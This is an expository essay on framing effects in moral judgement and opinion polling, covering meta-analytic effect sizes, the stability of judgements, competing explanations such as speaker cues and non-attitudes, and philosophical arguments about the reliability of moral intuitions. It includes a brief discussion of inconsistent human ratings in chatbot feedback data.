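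McDonald and colleagues pooled experiments on *valence framing*, in which one wording describes an outcome positively (lives saved) and another describes it negatively (lives lost). They started with 3,613 articles and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They converted each result to an effect size d and gave more weight to the more precise ones. In experiments that compared separate groups, the average was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57).

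The within-person experiments averaged 0.67, but this doesn't mean that wording affects people more when they see both versions. In these experiments, researchers divide the average change by the standard deviation of people's *changes* rather than of their answers. Changes often vary less than answers do, because someone who gives a high rating once tends to do so again. If answers are equally spread out under both wordings and correlate at r, then

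d (within) = d (between) / √(2(1 − r))

With a correlation of 0.72, a d of 0.50 becomes 0.67, so the two averages could describe the same effect.

Most of the data come from the disease problem. Of the 243 effect sizes from separate groups, 116 used the original problem, 91 used a modified version with a different number of lives or a different catastrophe, and only 36 used other moral scenarios. The average effect size was 0.55 for the original problem and 0.46 for the rest, most of which also used a version of the disease problem. If Demaree-Cotton is right that the disease problem doesn't measure moral judgement, the overall average of 0.50 may not be typical of framing effects on moral judgement.

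The type of participant seems to matter less than the research on numeracy might suggest. The average was 0.52 for students and 0.46 for others, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 0.50 both online and in person.

The choice of scenario and wording matters much more. The effects varied far more than chance would explain, and the researchers' estimate of that variation implies a standard deviation of about 0.32 for the true effects. If the true effects are normally distributed around 0.50, 95% of them lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. A pollster who writes two new versions of a question could therefore find no effect or one twice the average.

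### Studies that nobody published

Journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect than one that doesn't. A small experiment can only reach statistical significance if its result is large, so the published small experiments will exaggerate the effect.

McDonald and colleagues looked for publication bias with a *funnel plot*, a chart in which each dot is a result. A dot's horizontal position shows the size of the effect, and its height shows the precision of the estimate. Without publication bias, the imprecise results at the bottom should scatter evenly to the left and right of the average. In their chart the bottom left was nearly empty, meaning that few small studies had found small effects, and a statistical test confirmed that the chart was lopsided. Many dots also lay along the line at which a result just becomes statistically significant. The researchers suspect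 that journals rejected the weaker results or that experimenters adjusted their analyses until their results were significant.

They corrected for this with a method called *trim and fill*. It sets aside the most extreme results on the crowded side until the rest look symmetrical, and finds the centre of what remains. It then puts the extreme results back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side of the centre, and averages everything. This added 93 invented results to the 243 real ones, which lowered the average from 0.50 to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

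The correction depends on the assumption that studies are missing, but small experiments can also find larger effects for other reasons, for example if researchers with few participants explain the task more carefully. The disease problem allows a check, because Klein and colleagues reported all 36 of their samples regardless of the result. They found d = 0.60, which is above even the uncorrected average. Since 85% of the effect sizes in the meta-analysis come from the same problem or a variant of it, 0.22 is hard to believe as an estimate for that problem. It may be closer to the truth for other moral questions, but there are few large replications to compare it with. McDonald and colleagues conclude that the effect is between about a quarter and half of a standard deviation.

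Research on political questions has found similar results. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. (By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) The effects were small when participants encountered competing frames, which is closer to a real campaign, and the effects on behaviour were negligible. Respondents to a poll on a well-known issue have usually already heard the other side's description, so the smaller figure may be the better guide for such polls. This reasoning doesn't apply to unfamiliar issues, because the pollster's wording may be the only description respondents have heard.

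### From effect sizes to votes

To find out whether an effect of 0.22 or 0.50 can reverse a majority, we have to convert d into percentages. Imagine that each person's approval of an act is a point on a line, that most people are near the average with fewer towards either end (a normal curve), and that people say yes if their approval is above a fixed cut-off. A less favourable wording moves everyone down the line by d standard deviations. If a share p said yes under the first wording, the share under the second is

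new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d)

where Φ converts a distance from the average, in standard deviations, into the share of people below that point, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. If 70% say yes, for example, the average person is 0.52 standard deviations above the cut-off. Moving everyone down by 0.22 leaves the average 0.30 above it, and 62% still say yes.

| Support under the favourable wording | After d = 0.22 | After d = 0.50 | After d = 1.00 |
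|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 46% | 35% | 19% |
| 60% | 51% | 40% | 23% |
| 70% | 62% | 51% | 32% |
| 80% | 73% | 63% | 44% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 61% |

If everyone takes a side, the majority reverses when d is greater than Φ⁻¹(p). So an effect of 0.22 can reverse any majority below about 59%, and an effect of 0.50 can reverse any majority below about 69%. If support averages 50% across the two wordings, an effect of 0.22 means that about 54% say yes under one and 46% under the other, and an effect of 0.50 means that about 60% and 40% do.

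These are averages, and the top of the likely range is much higher. A shift of d = 1.00 turns even an 80% majority into a minority. Someone who has tested only one wording can't tell which column of the table applies.

In 2013, Gallup found 70% support for assisted dying with one question wording and 51% with another. This shift (d = 0.50) was almost large enough to change the majority.

A smaller effect can overturn a majority when a larger one doesn't. The fall from 94% to 78% in the trolley experiment by Lanteri and colleagues is a d of about 0.78, but it still left a large majority. The fall from 61% to 48% in Schuman and Presser's abortion poll took support below half with a d of only about 0.33. A drop from 94% requires a large shift because few people at that end of the curve are near the cut-off.

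A full reversal is harder when some people don't take a side. Suppose 55% are in favour, 35% are against and 10% have no opinion. Lowering everyone's support by 0.13 standard deviations is enough to remove the majority in favour, but creating a majority against takes about 0.39. Any effect in between leaves no majority on either side, as happened when Pew mentioned casualties in its question about Iraq.

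If a question contains two features that each lower approval by 0.22, and their effects add up, they could reverse a majority of up to 67%. McDonald and colleagues say it is still unclear whether framing effects add up, multiply or do neither. Gallup's two questions differed in six ways, which is one reason to be careful about using the average effect of a single change to predict a gap like the one between their results.

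### When the curve is misleading

All these figures assume a normal curve, but opinion on moral issues is often more divided than a normal curve implies. Suppose 55% of people rate an act 6 on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), and the other 45% rate it 2. The standard deviation is then about 2. If a new wording lowers everyone's rating by one point, d is 0.50, and the formula predicts that support will fall to 35%. But support stays at 55%, because people who move from 6 to 5 still think the act is right.

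On questions that few people have thought about, nearly everyone may answer close to the midpoint, so a small shift on the scale can reverse most of the verdicts. Demaree-Cotton points to older research suggesting that framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes or feel personally involved. She expects the effects to be weaker for everyday moral questions than for the unusual dilemmas that researchers prefer. The abortion poll is a reason not to assume that strong attitudes prevent framing effects, because many Americans feel strongly about abortion.

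The conversion also depends slightly on how researchers calculated d. They often score yes-or-no answers as 1 and 0. With that method, a d of 0.50 corresponds to about 62% against 38%, and a d of 0.22 to about 55.5% against 44.5%. The method also explains why an effect of 0.60 in the replication of the disease problem meant a gap of about 29 points, rather than the 24 that the normal curve would give.

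### Whether four judgements in five stay the same

Demaree-Cotton used a simpler measure. She treated the percentage-point gap in responses between two frames as the share of people whose judgement depended on the frame. By this measure, across 30 statistically significant effects, an average of 80% of people would have made the same judgement under either frame, with a range from 60% to 96%. She left out comparisons with no significant effect, and including them would have raised the average.

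The two averages are almost identical, although McDonald and colleagues say their results show moral intuitions to be less reliable than she suggests. An effect of 0.50 around an even split is a gap of 20 points, which by her method means that 80% of judgements stay the same. After the correction for missing studies, the gap is 9 points and 91% of judgements stay the same. The match is more striking because the two reviews cover different experiments. Nearly all of her effects come from changes of order, plus a few from replacing a named character with "you", while the meta-analysis covers positive and negative descriptions.

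The disagreement is mostly about what a gap between groups can tell us about individuals, and how much inconsistency is too much. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) had a similar disagreement with the philosopher Joshua May in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* May holds that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and only slightly. They dispute his estimates, but add that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if he were right.

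The critics have the stronger argument about individuals, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a is the share of people who would switch from yes to no when the wording changes, and b is the share who would switch from no to yes. Comparing two groups measures a − b, but the share who would change their answer is a + b. The gap between the groups is therefore the smallest share who could have changed, and the largest possible share depends on how lopsided opinion is.

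If 60% say yes under one wording and 40% under the other, between 20% and 100% of people could have changed their answer, since the 60% who say yes and the 40% who say no under the first wording could all switch. If the figures are 94% and 78%, the range narrows to between 16% and 28%. At most 22% can switch to no, because only 22% say no under the second wording, and at most 6% can switch to yes, because only 6% say no under the first. The "80% unchanged" is therefore a maximum, and the true figure could be much lower for evenly divided questions.

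A change in wording is very unlikely to make everyone switch sides, but it could plausibly move some people in each direction. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment in Switzerland during a heated referendum on immigration. Voters moved further towards the position of the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favoured. When two parties' supporters move apart like this, a pollster may see little change in the national figure and conclude that the wording had no effect.

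Demaree-Cotton concedes that if framing determines 20% of judgements, everyone may change their judgements a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people may change theirs every time while the rest never do. She suspects the truth is somewhere in between, but comparing separate groups can't settle the question.

### Asking the same people twice

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong designed their within-person study to avoid these problems. They tested four types of moral framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable. This is a more limited claim than saying that most people's moral views depend on wording.

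In a larger experiment, *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs. This figure isn't directly comparable to Demaree-Cotton's 20%, because it counts any difference, including a move from "strongly" to "somewhat" on the same side. The ratings in the inconsistent pairs were about 1.7 points apart on average, so many of them may not have involved a different verdict.

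People then judged the same cases again. They removed the difference completely in 46% of the inconsistent pairs, reduced it in another 17%, left it unchanged in 30% and increased it in the rest. Total inconsistency fell by 38% when both cases were on the same screen and by 23% when they were on separate screens. So people will correct a good part of the effect of presentation if they get the chance.

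### Changing an answer when nothing else changes

People also change their answers when asked an identically worded question again, and a within-person study will count some of these changes as framing effects unless it can separate the two.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured how often people change their moral judgments when asked again. They gave 288 people, nearly all in Britain, six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether the agent should do it. Six to eight days later, the same people judged the same six cases in the same order, with only the characters' names altered. Nearly half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not", which matters more for a majority. That share ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas, and just over half of the participants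 crossed the midpoint at least once.

Changing a rating after thinking a case over would not be a concern. To test whether this explained the changes, the researchers brought 241 participants back for a third round. People who change their minds for a reason should usually keep their new view, but those who had changed their ratings between the first two rounds were more likely to change them again. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the cases accounted for only about 19% of the reversals.

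Choices about scarce kidneys, which may seem less artificial than trolley dilemmas, give similar results. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, over ten sessions in two weeks. On average, people changed between 10% and 18% of their answers to the controversial cases. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues gave more than 400 people such choices in three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases about 6% to 20% of the time.

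These rates are as high as many framing effects. If 25% of people answer differently when asked a second wording a week later, perhaps 14 of those 25 points would have appeared even if the wording had stayed the same. A within-person study therefore needs a comparison group that answers the *same* wording twice.

Random changes in people's answers, however, largely cancel out in the total. Suppose 62% of people have a settled view in favour of a rule, the rest are against it, and each person has a 7.5% chance of giving the opposite answer by mistake or on a whim each time they are asked. About 14% of people will then answer differently in two surveys. But both surveys will find about 60% in favour, apart from sampling error, because roughly as many people switch in one direction as in the other. The noise makes the majority look slightly smaller than it is, but won't reverse it unless people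 answer against their own view more than half the time.

A framing effect moves people mostly in one direction, so even a small one can reverse a narrow majority. At the corrected estimate of 0.22, only 9 people in 100 need to change their answers to turn 54% in favour into 54% against. That is fewer than changed their answers in a week for no apparent reason. A small shift in one direction is a bigger problem than a lot of random inconsistency for a pollster who wants to know what the majority thinks, but the inconsistency may well matter more to anyone who wants to record one person's moral views.

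### Disgust and other passing influences

McDonald and colleagues distinguish the effects of how a case is presented from the effects of the circumstances of the person judging it, such as a bad smell in the room. Psychologists once reported many effects of such circumstances, including that people who feel disgust for an unrelated reason condemn wrongdoing more harshly.

In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies on this question and found an average effect of d = 0.11. That would be enough to move an evenly divided public from about 52% to 48%. The effect nearly disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. The corresponding correction to studies of positive and negative wording left an effect of d = 0.22.

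Research on *priming*, in which a subtle cue is supposed to change what people think or do without their noticing, has had similar trouble. According to a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, philosophers used to group priming with framing as evidence that barely noticeable influences easily change people's judgements. Many of the best-known priming results have since failed to replicate, while the framing results still look solid, and the post argues that the two should no longer be grouped together. Pollsters probably don't need to worry much about subtle cues such as a dirty kitchen, but they do need to worry about whether a question mentions the people who will live or the people who will die.

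## Whether two wordings ask the same question

Someone who says yes to one wording and no to another has contradicted herself only if both wordings ask the same question. She may have understood them differently. She may have reasons on both sides and think of different ones each time. Or she may have had no opinion and made one up because a pollster wanted an answer. Any of these would produce the same gap in answers between two halves of a sample given different wordings, but their effects would differ if researchers changed something else about the survey.

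### What listeners learn from a speaker's choice of words

"The cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" pass the test for equivalent wordings. Sher and McKenzie object in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that the test ignores the speaker. People don't choose their descriptions at random, so a listener can learn something from the speaker's choice of wording, in addition to learning that the cup is at the halfway mark.

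In one experiment, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of people whose die had five. Speakers tend to mention whatever turned up more often than they expected.

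A listener can therefore reason backwards. Let C be some background fact, and let "A" and "B" be two equivalent descriptions. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true, so that

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

then C is more probable after a listener hears "A" than after she hears "B". Suppose a listener thinks that the two dice are equally likely. If she hears "black came up three times out of six", the chance that the die has only one black side is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If she hears "white came up three times out of six", it is about 21%. Both sentences are true of the same six rolls.

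People seem to pick up such hints. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass and an empty one and had them pour water from one to the other. They then asked them to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. When asked for a half-empty cup, participants were more likely to choose the glass that had started full.

A speaker's wording can also reveal what they approve of. When participants described a research team to a supervisor, they were more likely to mention its success rate if they had read that the team was brilliant than if they had read that it was incompetent, even though the rate was the same. A respondent who reads Gallup's phrase "by some painless means" might likewise guess that the pollster sees nothing wrong with the practice. The guess would be sensible in conversation, but it is wrong in a split ballot, where the wording is assigned at random.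 Her answer would then partly reflect an opinion she attributes to Gallup.

The disease problem is harder to explain this way, and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether the explanation works there. In a preliminary experiment, people read a full description of both programmes, said which they preferred and then described them for a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it by the lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So describing the certain programme by the lives saved is some evidence that the speaker favours it. But participants usually described the gamble by both its survivors and its deaths, whereas each version of the disease problem describes both programmes only by lives saved or only by deaths. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, concede that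 an account of this kind would still have to explain why describing both options as gains recommends one over the other.

### "At least 200"

Respondents may also read the numbers differently from the researcher. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) describes an experiment he published in 2014 that adapted the disease problem to a war-torn region with 600 people at risk. After participants had chosen, he asked what they had taken "200" or "400" to mean. Sixty-four percent answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most".

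Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the numbers as minimums can choose the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second without contradicting herself. Mandel found a framing effect only among people who reported reading the numbers this way.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people reported how they interpreted the wording only after they had chosen, and some may have picked the interpretation that justified their choice. A safer method is to randomly assign people to a clearer wording, and researchers have tried two such wordings.

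The first adds the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose to save 200 people for certain and 26% chose to let 400 die for certain. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap halved. But the reduction was not statistically significant, with only about 38 people per version. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also used the word in a classroom version, and in his two most recent classes, with 250 students in total, the figures were 63% and 25%. Mandel welcomed the replication but was still defending the "at least" explanation in 2015.

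The second method is to state both halves of the outcome, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". In Mandel's experiment, this cut the "at least" readings to 24% and removed the framing effect. In a much larger study, DeKay's (2026) *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, it only reduced the effect. The 1,697 American adults in that study each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

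| Description of the certain option | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half of the outcome, as in 1981 | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both halves | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

Neither pair of wordings reversed the majority, since most choices were for the certain option throughout, but more than half of the effect depended on leaving something out. That doesn't show that people had been reading "at least", because stating both halves also gives each option a good side and a bad side. DeKay points out that a theory on which people respond to this balance makes the same predictions as the simplest version of Mandel's. In DeKay's data, the description of the gamble mattered nearly twice as much as that of the certain option. Mandel had found that fewer people read "at least" into the gamble, so his theory would predict the opposite.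 McKenzie and colleagues add that "at least" is an implausible reading of a sum of money in a bet, and bets produce the same pattern of choices.

The "at least" reading probably accounts for some of the original effect, but not easily for the 10 points that remained when people were shown all the numbers.

Fisher makes a related defence of respondents, arguing that people need not be irrational if they respond differently to two descriptions they don't recognise as equivalent. This seems fair to someone who reads "200 saved" and never subtracts to find how many die. It helps the pollster less, because the two results are still opposite.

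### Valuing one outcome in two ways

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that it can be rational to value the same outcome differently under two descriptions, even when you know they describe the same thing. According to McKenzie and colleagues, he has in mind people whose values conflict. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who could leave the country to fight the Nazis or stay at home to support his mother. Leaving is both "joining the fight" and "abandoning my mother", and he cares about both the fight and his mother. Bermúdez thinks a rational person should be able to see the choice from each side and ask what the two views have in common. If the conflict stays unresolved, the student may favour leaving under one description and oppose it under the other.

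An obvious objection is that the student must either stay or leave, and if he leaves he will be both joining the fight and abandoning his mother, whatever he calls it. If his decision depends on the description he heard last, then whoever spoke to him last has decided for him. Bermúdez could reply that the student's values don't rank the two options, so neither choice is a mistake. That is a good defence of either choice, but it doesn't justify letting the description decide between them.

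The claim is also difficult to apply to polls, because Bermúdez praises people who consider a problem under several descriptions, and a respondent in a split ballot sees only one. Bermúdez doesn't use the idea to explain the disease problem.

### Answering from the reasons that come to mind

Sartre's student knows he is torn, but *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) assumes that most people are torn over most political issues, whether or not they have noticed. Zaller and Feldman wanted to explain why people so often change their answers when asked again, and why seemingly trivial changes to a questionnaire affect the results. They thought it implausible that people have an opinion on every specific question a pollster might ask, and they replaced that idea with three assumptions.

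They assume first that a person holds various *considerations* about an issue, meaning reasons for deciding it one way or the other. When a pollster asks about the issue, only some of these come to mind, partly by chance, and those she has thought about recently come more easily. She then answers by averaging the ones that came to mind.

Suppose a woman has six reasons for letting doctors help dying patients end their lives and four reasons against, all equally strong. If she considered all ten, she would say yes every time. But suppose only three come to mind, with every set of three equally likely, and she goes with the majority of them. Of the 120 possible sets, 20 contain three reasons in favour and 60 contain two in favour and one against, so the probability that she says yes is 80 in 120, or 67%. If the pollster rings again in a month and she draws a fresh set, there is a 44% chance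 that her two answers will differ, even though her reasons haven't changed.

If the question always brings to mind one particular reason against, as the word "suicide" might, the other two come from the remaining nine. She then says yes only if both are in favour, which has a probability of 15 in 36, or 42%. If the question instead always brings to mind a reason in favour, such as relief from pain, the probability that she says yes is 30 in 36, or 83%. In a country where everyone was like her, 83% would say yes in one poll and 58% would say no in the other, even though nobody had misread the question or taken a hint from it.

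The model also predicts that wording should matter less to people who think of more reasons.

| Wording | Chance of "yes" if three reasons come to mind | Chance of "yes" if seven do |
|---|---|---|
| Brings up no particular reason | 67% | 83% |
| Always brings up a reason in favour | 83% | 88% |
| Always brings up a reason against | 42% | 76% |

When respondents have seven reasons in mind, the gap between the two slanted wordings falls from 42 points to 12, and both wordings produce a majority in favour.

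The first assumption has some support. People invited to talk through the issues in standard policy questions regularly bring up considerations on both sides. Psychologists have also proposed how a single word could influence which considerations people think of. As Leong (2017) describes it, people who read that ground beef is "lean" look first for good things about it, and end up finding more of them than people who look first for bad things.

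The prediction about thinking harder has less support, since a pause to reflect didn't help the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study. Perhaps they spent the extra time on the reasons they already had in mind, but explanations like this are easy to supply after the fact. Almost any shift can be made to fit the model by supposing that the wording brought up the right considerations, so a fair test has to record people's considerations separately from their answers. Zaller has since acknowledged that the model in his 1992 book, which builds on the same assumptions, overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

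### People with no opinion

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions more than once, their earlier answers often predicted their later ones poorly. He concluded that many of them had no opinion on the issue and were answering more or less at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

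Around 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law that didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

Non-attitudes matter here only if the wording influences how people with no opinion answer, because random answers alone won't reverse a majority. Suppose that 36% of people firmly support a rule, 34% firmly oppose it and 30% have no view. If two-thirds of the last group say yes to a wording that favours the rule and one-third say yes to a wording that doesn't, support is 56% in the first poll and 46% in the second, so the majority reverses even though nobody who had an opinion has changed it.

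Companies that build chatbots may have the same problem. Many of them use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate or compare a chatbot's replies and the training steers it towards the kind they prefer. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these ratings may not reflect genuine preferences, and that developers should check this before they work out how to combine them.

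The researchers reanalysed two existing sets of ratings. In the first, they found 44 cases in which the same person rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly by judging whether the exchange contained anything to have a preference about. They admit that a missing opinion and a very unstable one can look identical in the data. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, their count doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

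In the second set, people had rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the time a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people changed their rating by that much, but the average moved by only about 1 point, so the changes cancelled out, as random ones would. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% changed by that much and the average moved by 15 points, which looks like an effect of wording. But it's doubtful that this pair was equivalent, because one request was to "rapidly increase reactivity" and the other was to "maximize reactor power output", which a careful rater could find less alarming.

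The researchers also ran their own framing survey, but it adds very little to the case. It had only 15 participants and tested only two pairs of prompts. The average shift was 17.7 points, and it was statistically significant for one pair but not the other. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with an average shift that large.

Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The consistent raters had judged requests about 13 points more harmful on average. They may have had firmer opinions, but someone who rates almost everything near 100 will also look consistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore favour severe ones, whether or not they have thought about the question.

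### Tests that could separate the explanations

A single split ballot can't show which explanation is right. Asking people the same question twice can't either, because the woman with ten reasons gives different answers 44% of the time, close to the 50% for someone who tosses a coin. Researchers have to add something to the survey that should affect answers if one explanation is right but not if the others are.

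| Change to the survey | If the wordings conveyed different information | If different reasons came to mind | If people had no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that chance picked the wording | Gap shrinks, if people were taking hints | Gap stays | Gap stays, unless they were taking hints |
| State every fact in both versions | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks only if the facts prompt new reasons | Little change |
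| Have people list reasons on both sides first | Little change | Gap shrinks | Little change |
| Ask first whether they have an opinion | Little change | Little change | Gap shrinks |
| Repeat one wording many times | Same answer nearly every time | Answers vary but lean one way | Answers vary with no lean |

The explanations can overlap, since people with no opinion may well be the most likely to take a hint from the pollster's choice of words. The first change should therefore be combined with the fourth. If telling people that the wording was chosen at random closes the gap, but only among those who say they have no opinion, then both explanations are partly right.

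Researchers can also show people both versions and ask whether it is reasonable to answer them differently. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who noticed their own conflicting answers to the disease problem were puzzled and wished to be consistent, but they gave no figures. In two experiments by Frisch (1993), which McKenzie and colleagues review, 69% and 47% of the people who had shown the framing effect said afterwards that they should treat the two versions the same. In McKenzie and colleagues' own study, about 20% of participants changed their answer between the two versions. After learning that only the wording differed, those people rated different answers as fairly reasonable (1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3), and reading arguments on both sides hardly changed their ratings.

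People who keep both answers after seeing the versions together are probably not basing them on a misreading of "200". They may be torn, as Zaller and Feldman would expect, or reluctant to admit a mistake. The figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments.

Pollsters can also test whether people are indifferent between two programmes or have no settled preference by slightly improving one of them. Someone who is exactly indifferent should then choose the improved programme, while someone who can't rank the two may still be unable to. If a pollster adds one life to the number saved by the certain programme and many people's choices still depend on the wording, those people were not simply indifferent.

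These comparisons need large samples. Testing whether a coin-toss announcement *changes* the gap between wordings takes four groups. With 1,000 people in total and opinion near an even split, chance can move the result by about 12 points either way, twice as much as it would move a simple gap between two halves of the sample. Reducing that to 5 points would take more than 6,000 people.

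## Whether an unstable majority is evidence of what is right

If two wordings are equivalent, the question has one right answer, and the majority changes sides between the wordings, then most people must have answered wrongly under one of them. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of several of the framing studies, has used this to argue against trusting moral judgements that people can't support with reasons. He is arguing against *moral intuitionism*, the view that people are entitled to some moral beliefs just because they understand them, without inferring them from anything else. Opinion polls mostly collect judgements of this kind, since pollsters rarely ask people for their reasons.

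Demaree-Cotton quotes the version of the argument that he published in 2008, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, they aren't entitled to those intuitions without support from other beliefs.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
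4. People ought to know that they are.
5. So in those circumstances, people aren't entitled to their intuitions without support from other beliefs.

The second premise relies on the fact that contrary verdicts on equivalent wordings can't both be right. In Demaree-Cotton's example, someone who thinks it is wrong to turn the trolley must, to be consistent, also think it wrong when the story is told in a Scottish accent. The same applies when the story mentions the people saved instead of the person killed.

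Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues think that people can still defend moral beliefs by inferring them from other things they believe, but not by intuition alone. He isn't claiming that these intuitions are false. If he is right, anyone who cites a majority as moral evidence also has to supply an argument, and may find that the majority adds no further support.

### How much error a reversal proves

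Suppose a researcher gives two equivalent wordings to equal numbers of people, and let m be the share who accept the proposal, averaged over the two. If accepting is right, everyone who rejected the proposal was wrong, which is a share of 1 − m. If rejecting is right, the share who were wrong is m. So

share of wrong answers ≥ the smaller of m and 1 − m

In the disease problem, the shares choosing the certain programme were 72% and 22%, so m is 47%. Even without knowing which programme was right, we can conclude that either 47% or 53% of the answers were wrong.

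Part of this error comes from ordinary disagreement. The bound would still be 47% if wording had no effect and 47% of students chose the certain programme under both wordings. If nobody switches against the general trend, then out of 100 students, 22 would choose the certain programme under either wording, 28 would gamble under either, and 50 would switch with the wording. Those 50 are right under one wording and wrong under the other, so they give an average of 25 wrong answers per wording. Disagreement adds at least 22 more, because one of the two consistent groups is wrong under both wordings.

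The switching alone therefore proves an error rate of half the gap between the wordings. Half the gap can't exceed 50%, so framing effects can't by themselves show that people are wrong more often than right (Andow 2016, *Reliable but not home free?*). But a lower error rate can still matter. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks nobody is entitled to a belief with a 45% chance of being wrong, and the error rate in the disease problem is above that limit.

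The minimum share of wrong answers is much lower where opinion is lopsided. In the trolley experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% accepted diverting the trolley in one order and 78% in the other, so at least 14% of the answers were wrong, and 86% were wrong if diverting the trolley is wrong.

All this assumes that exactly one answer is correct. That assumption is safe when a survey asks whether an act is permissible, because "permissible" and "not permissible" can't both be true. It is less safe for the disease problem, because Tversky and Kahneman asked which programme people would favour. If a government may adopt either programme, nobody made a moral mistake by favouring one of them, and the bound falls to zero. Students who followed the wording chose for an arbitrary reason, but people often do that when both options are permissible.

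The result is different if the pollster asks which programme is morally *better*. If the programmes are equally good, everyone who names one is wrong, and the pollster did not offer the right answer, "equally good."

### Judgements that keep their direction

Demaree-Cotton accepts that framing effects reveal error, but she thinks Sinnott-Armstrong has to show how much, because an intuition is unreliable only if the frame is likely enough to have determined it. Sinnott-Armstrong called the probability of error large without estimating it from the studies. She estimates that people would give the same verdict under either frame about 80% of the time, well above the 55% that he considers too low.

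That comparison needs two corrections. The 20% of judgements that depend on the frame are wrong under only one of the two frames, so they account for an error rate of 10%, which helps her case. But Andow objects that she confuses consistency with reliability, since people can give the same wrong answer every time. Framing experiments can't show whether the other 80% of judgements are right.

McDonald and colleagues replied to Joshua May that even a low error rate can matter. In their later meta-analysis, they argue that how much error people should tolerate depends on what is at stake. A 10% error rate may be acceptable in judgements about imaginary trolley cases but too high in judgements that can break up families.

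Several frames may also affect an answer at once. If each of three independent features of a question had a 20% chance of determining the answer, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and replies that nobody had tested whether framing effects combine in this way.

Framing might not affect some convictions. As an example, Demaree-Cotton mentions the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, who insists that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that deliberately torturing a child is wrong. He is surely right, but pollsters have little reason to ask about that. People cite majorities on questions that divide opinion, where a small shift is most likely to matter.

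Respondents also differ in ways her average doesn't show, as she acknowledges. Of the 72 students in every 100 who chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, about 50 (69%) would have chosen the gamble under the other wording. The 28 who gambled despite the favourable wording would probably have gambled anyway. An answer that goes against the slant of a question is therefore a better guide to what someone thinks than one that follows it, and in the disease problem each majority consisted largely of people swayed by the wording.

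### Changes in strength

Andow is willing to grant that framing does not change most verdicts, but he worries that it changes how strongly people hold them. For example, the average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) might be 1.2 under one wording and 2.5 under another. People would disagree with the statement under both wordings, but much more strongly under the first.

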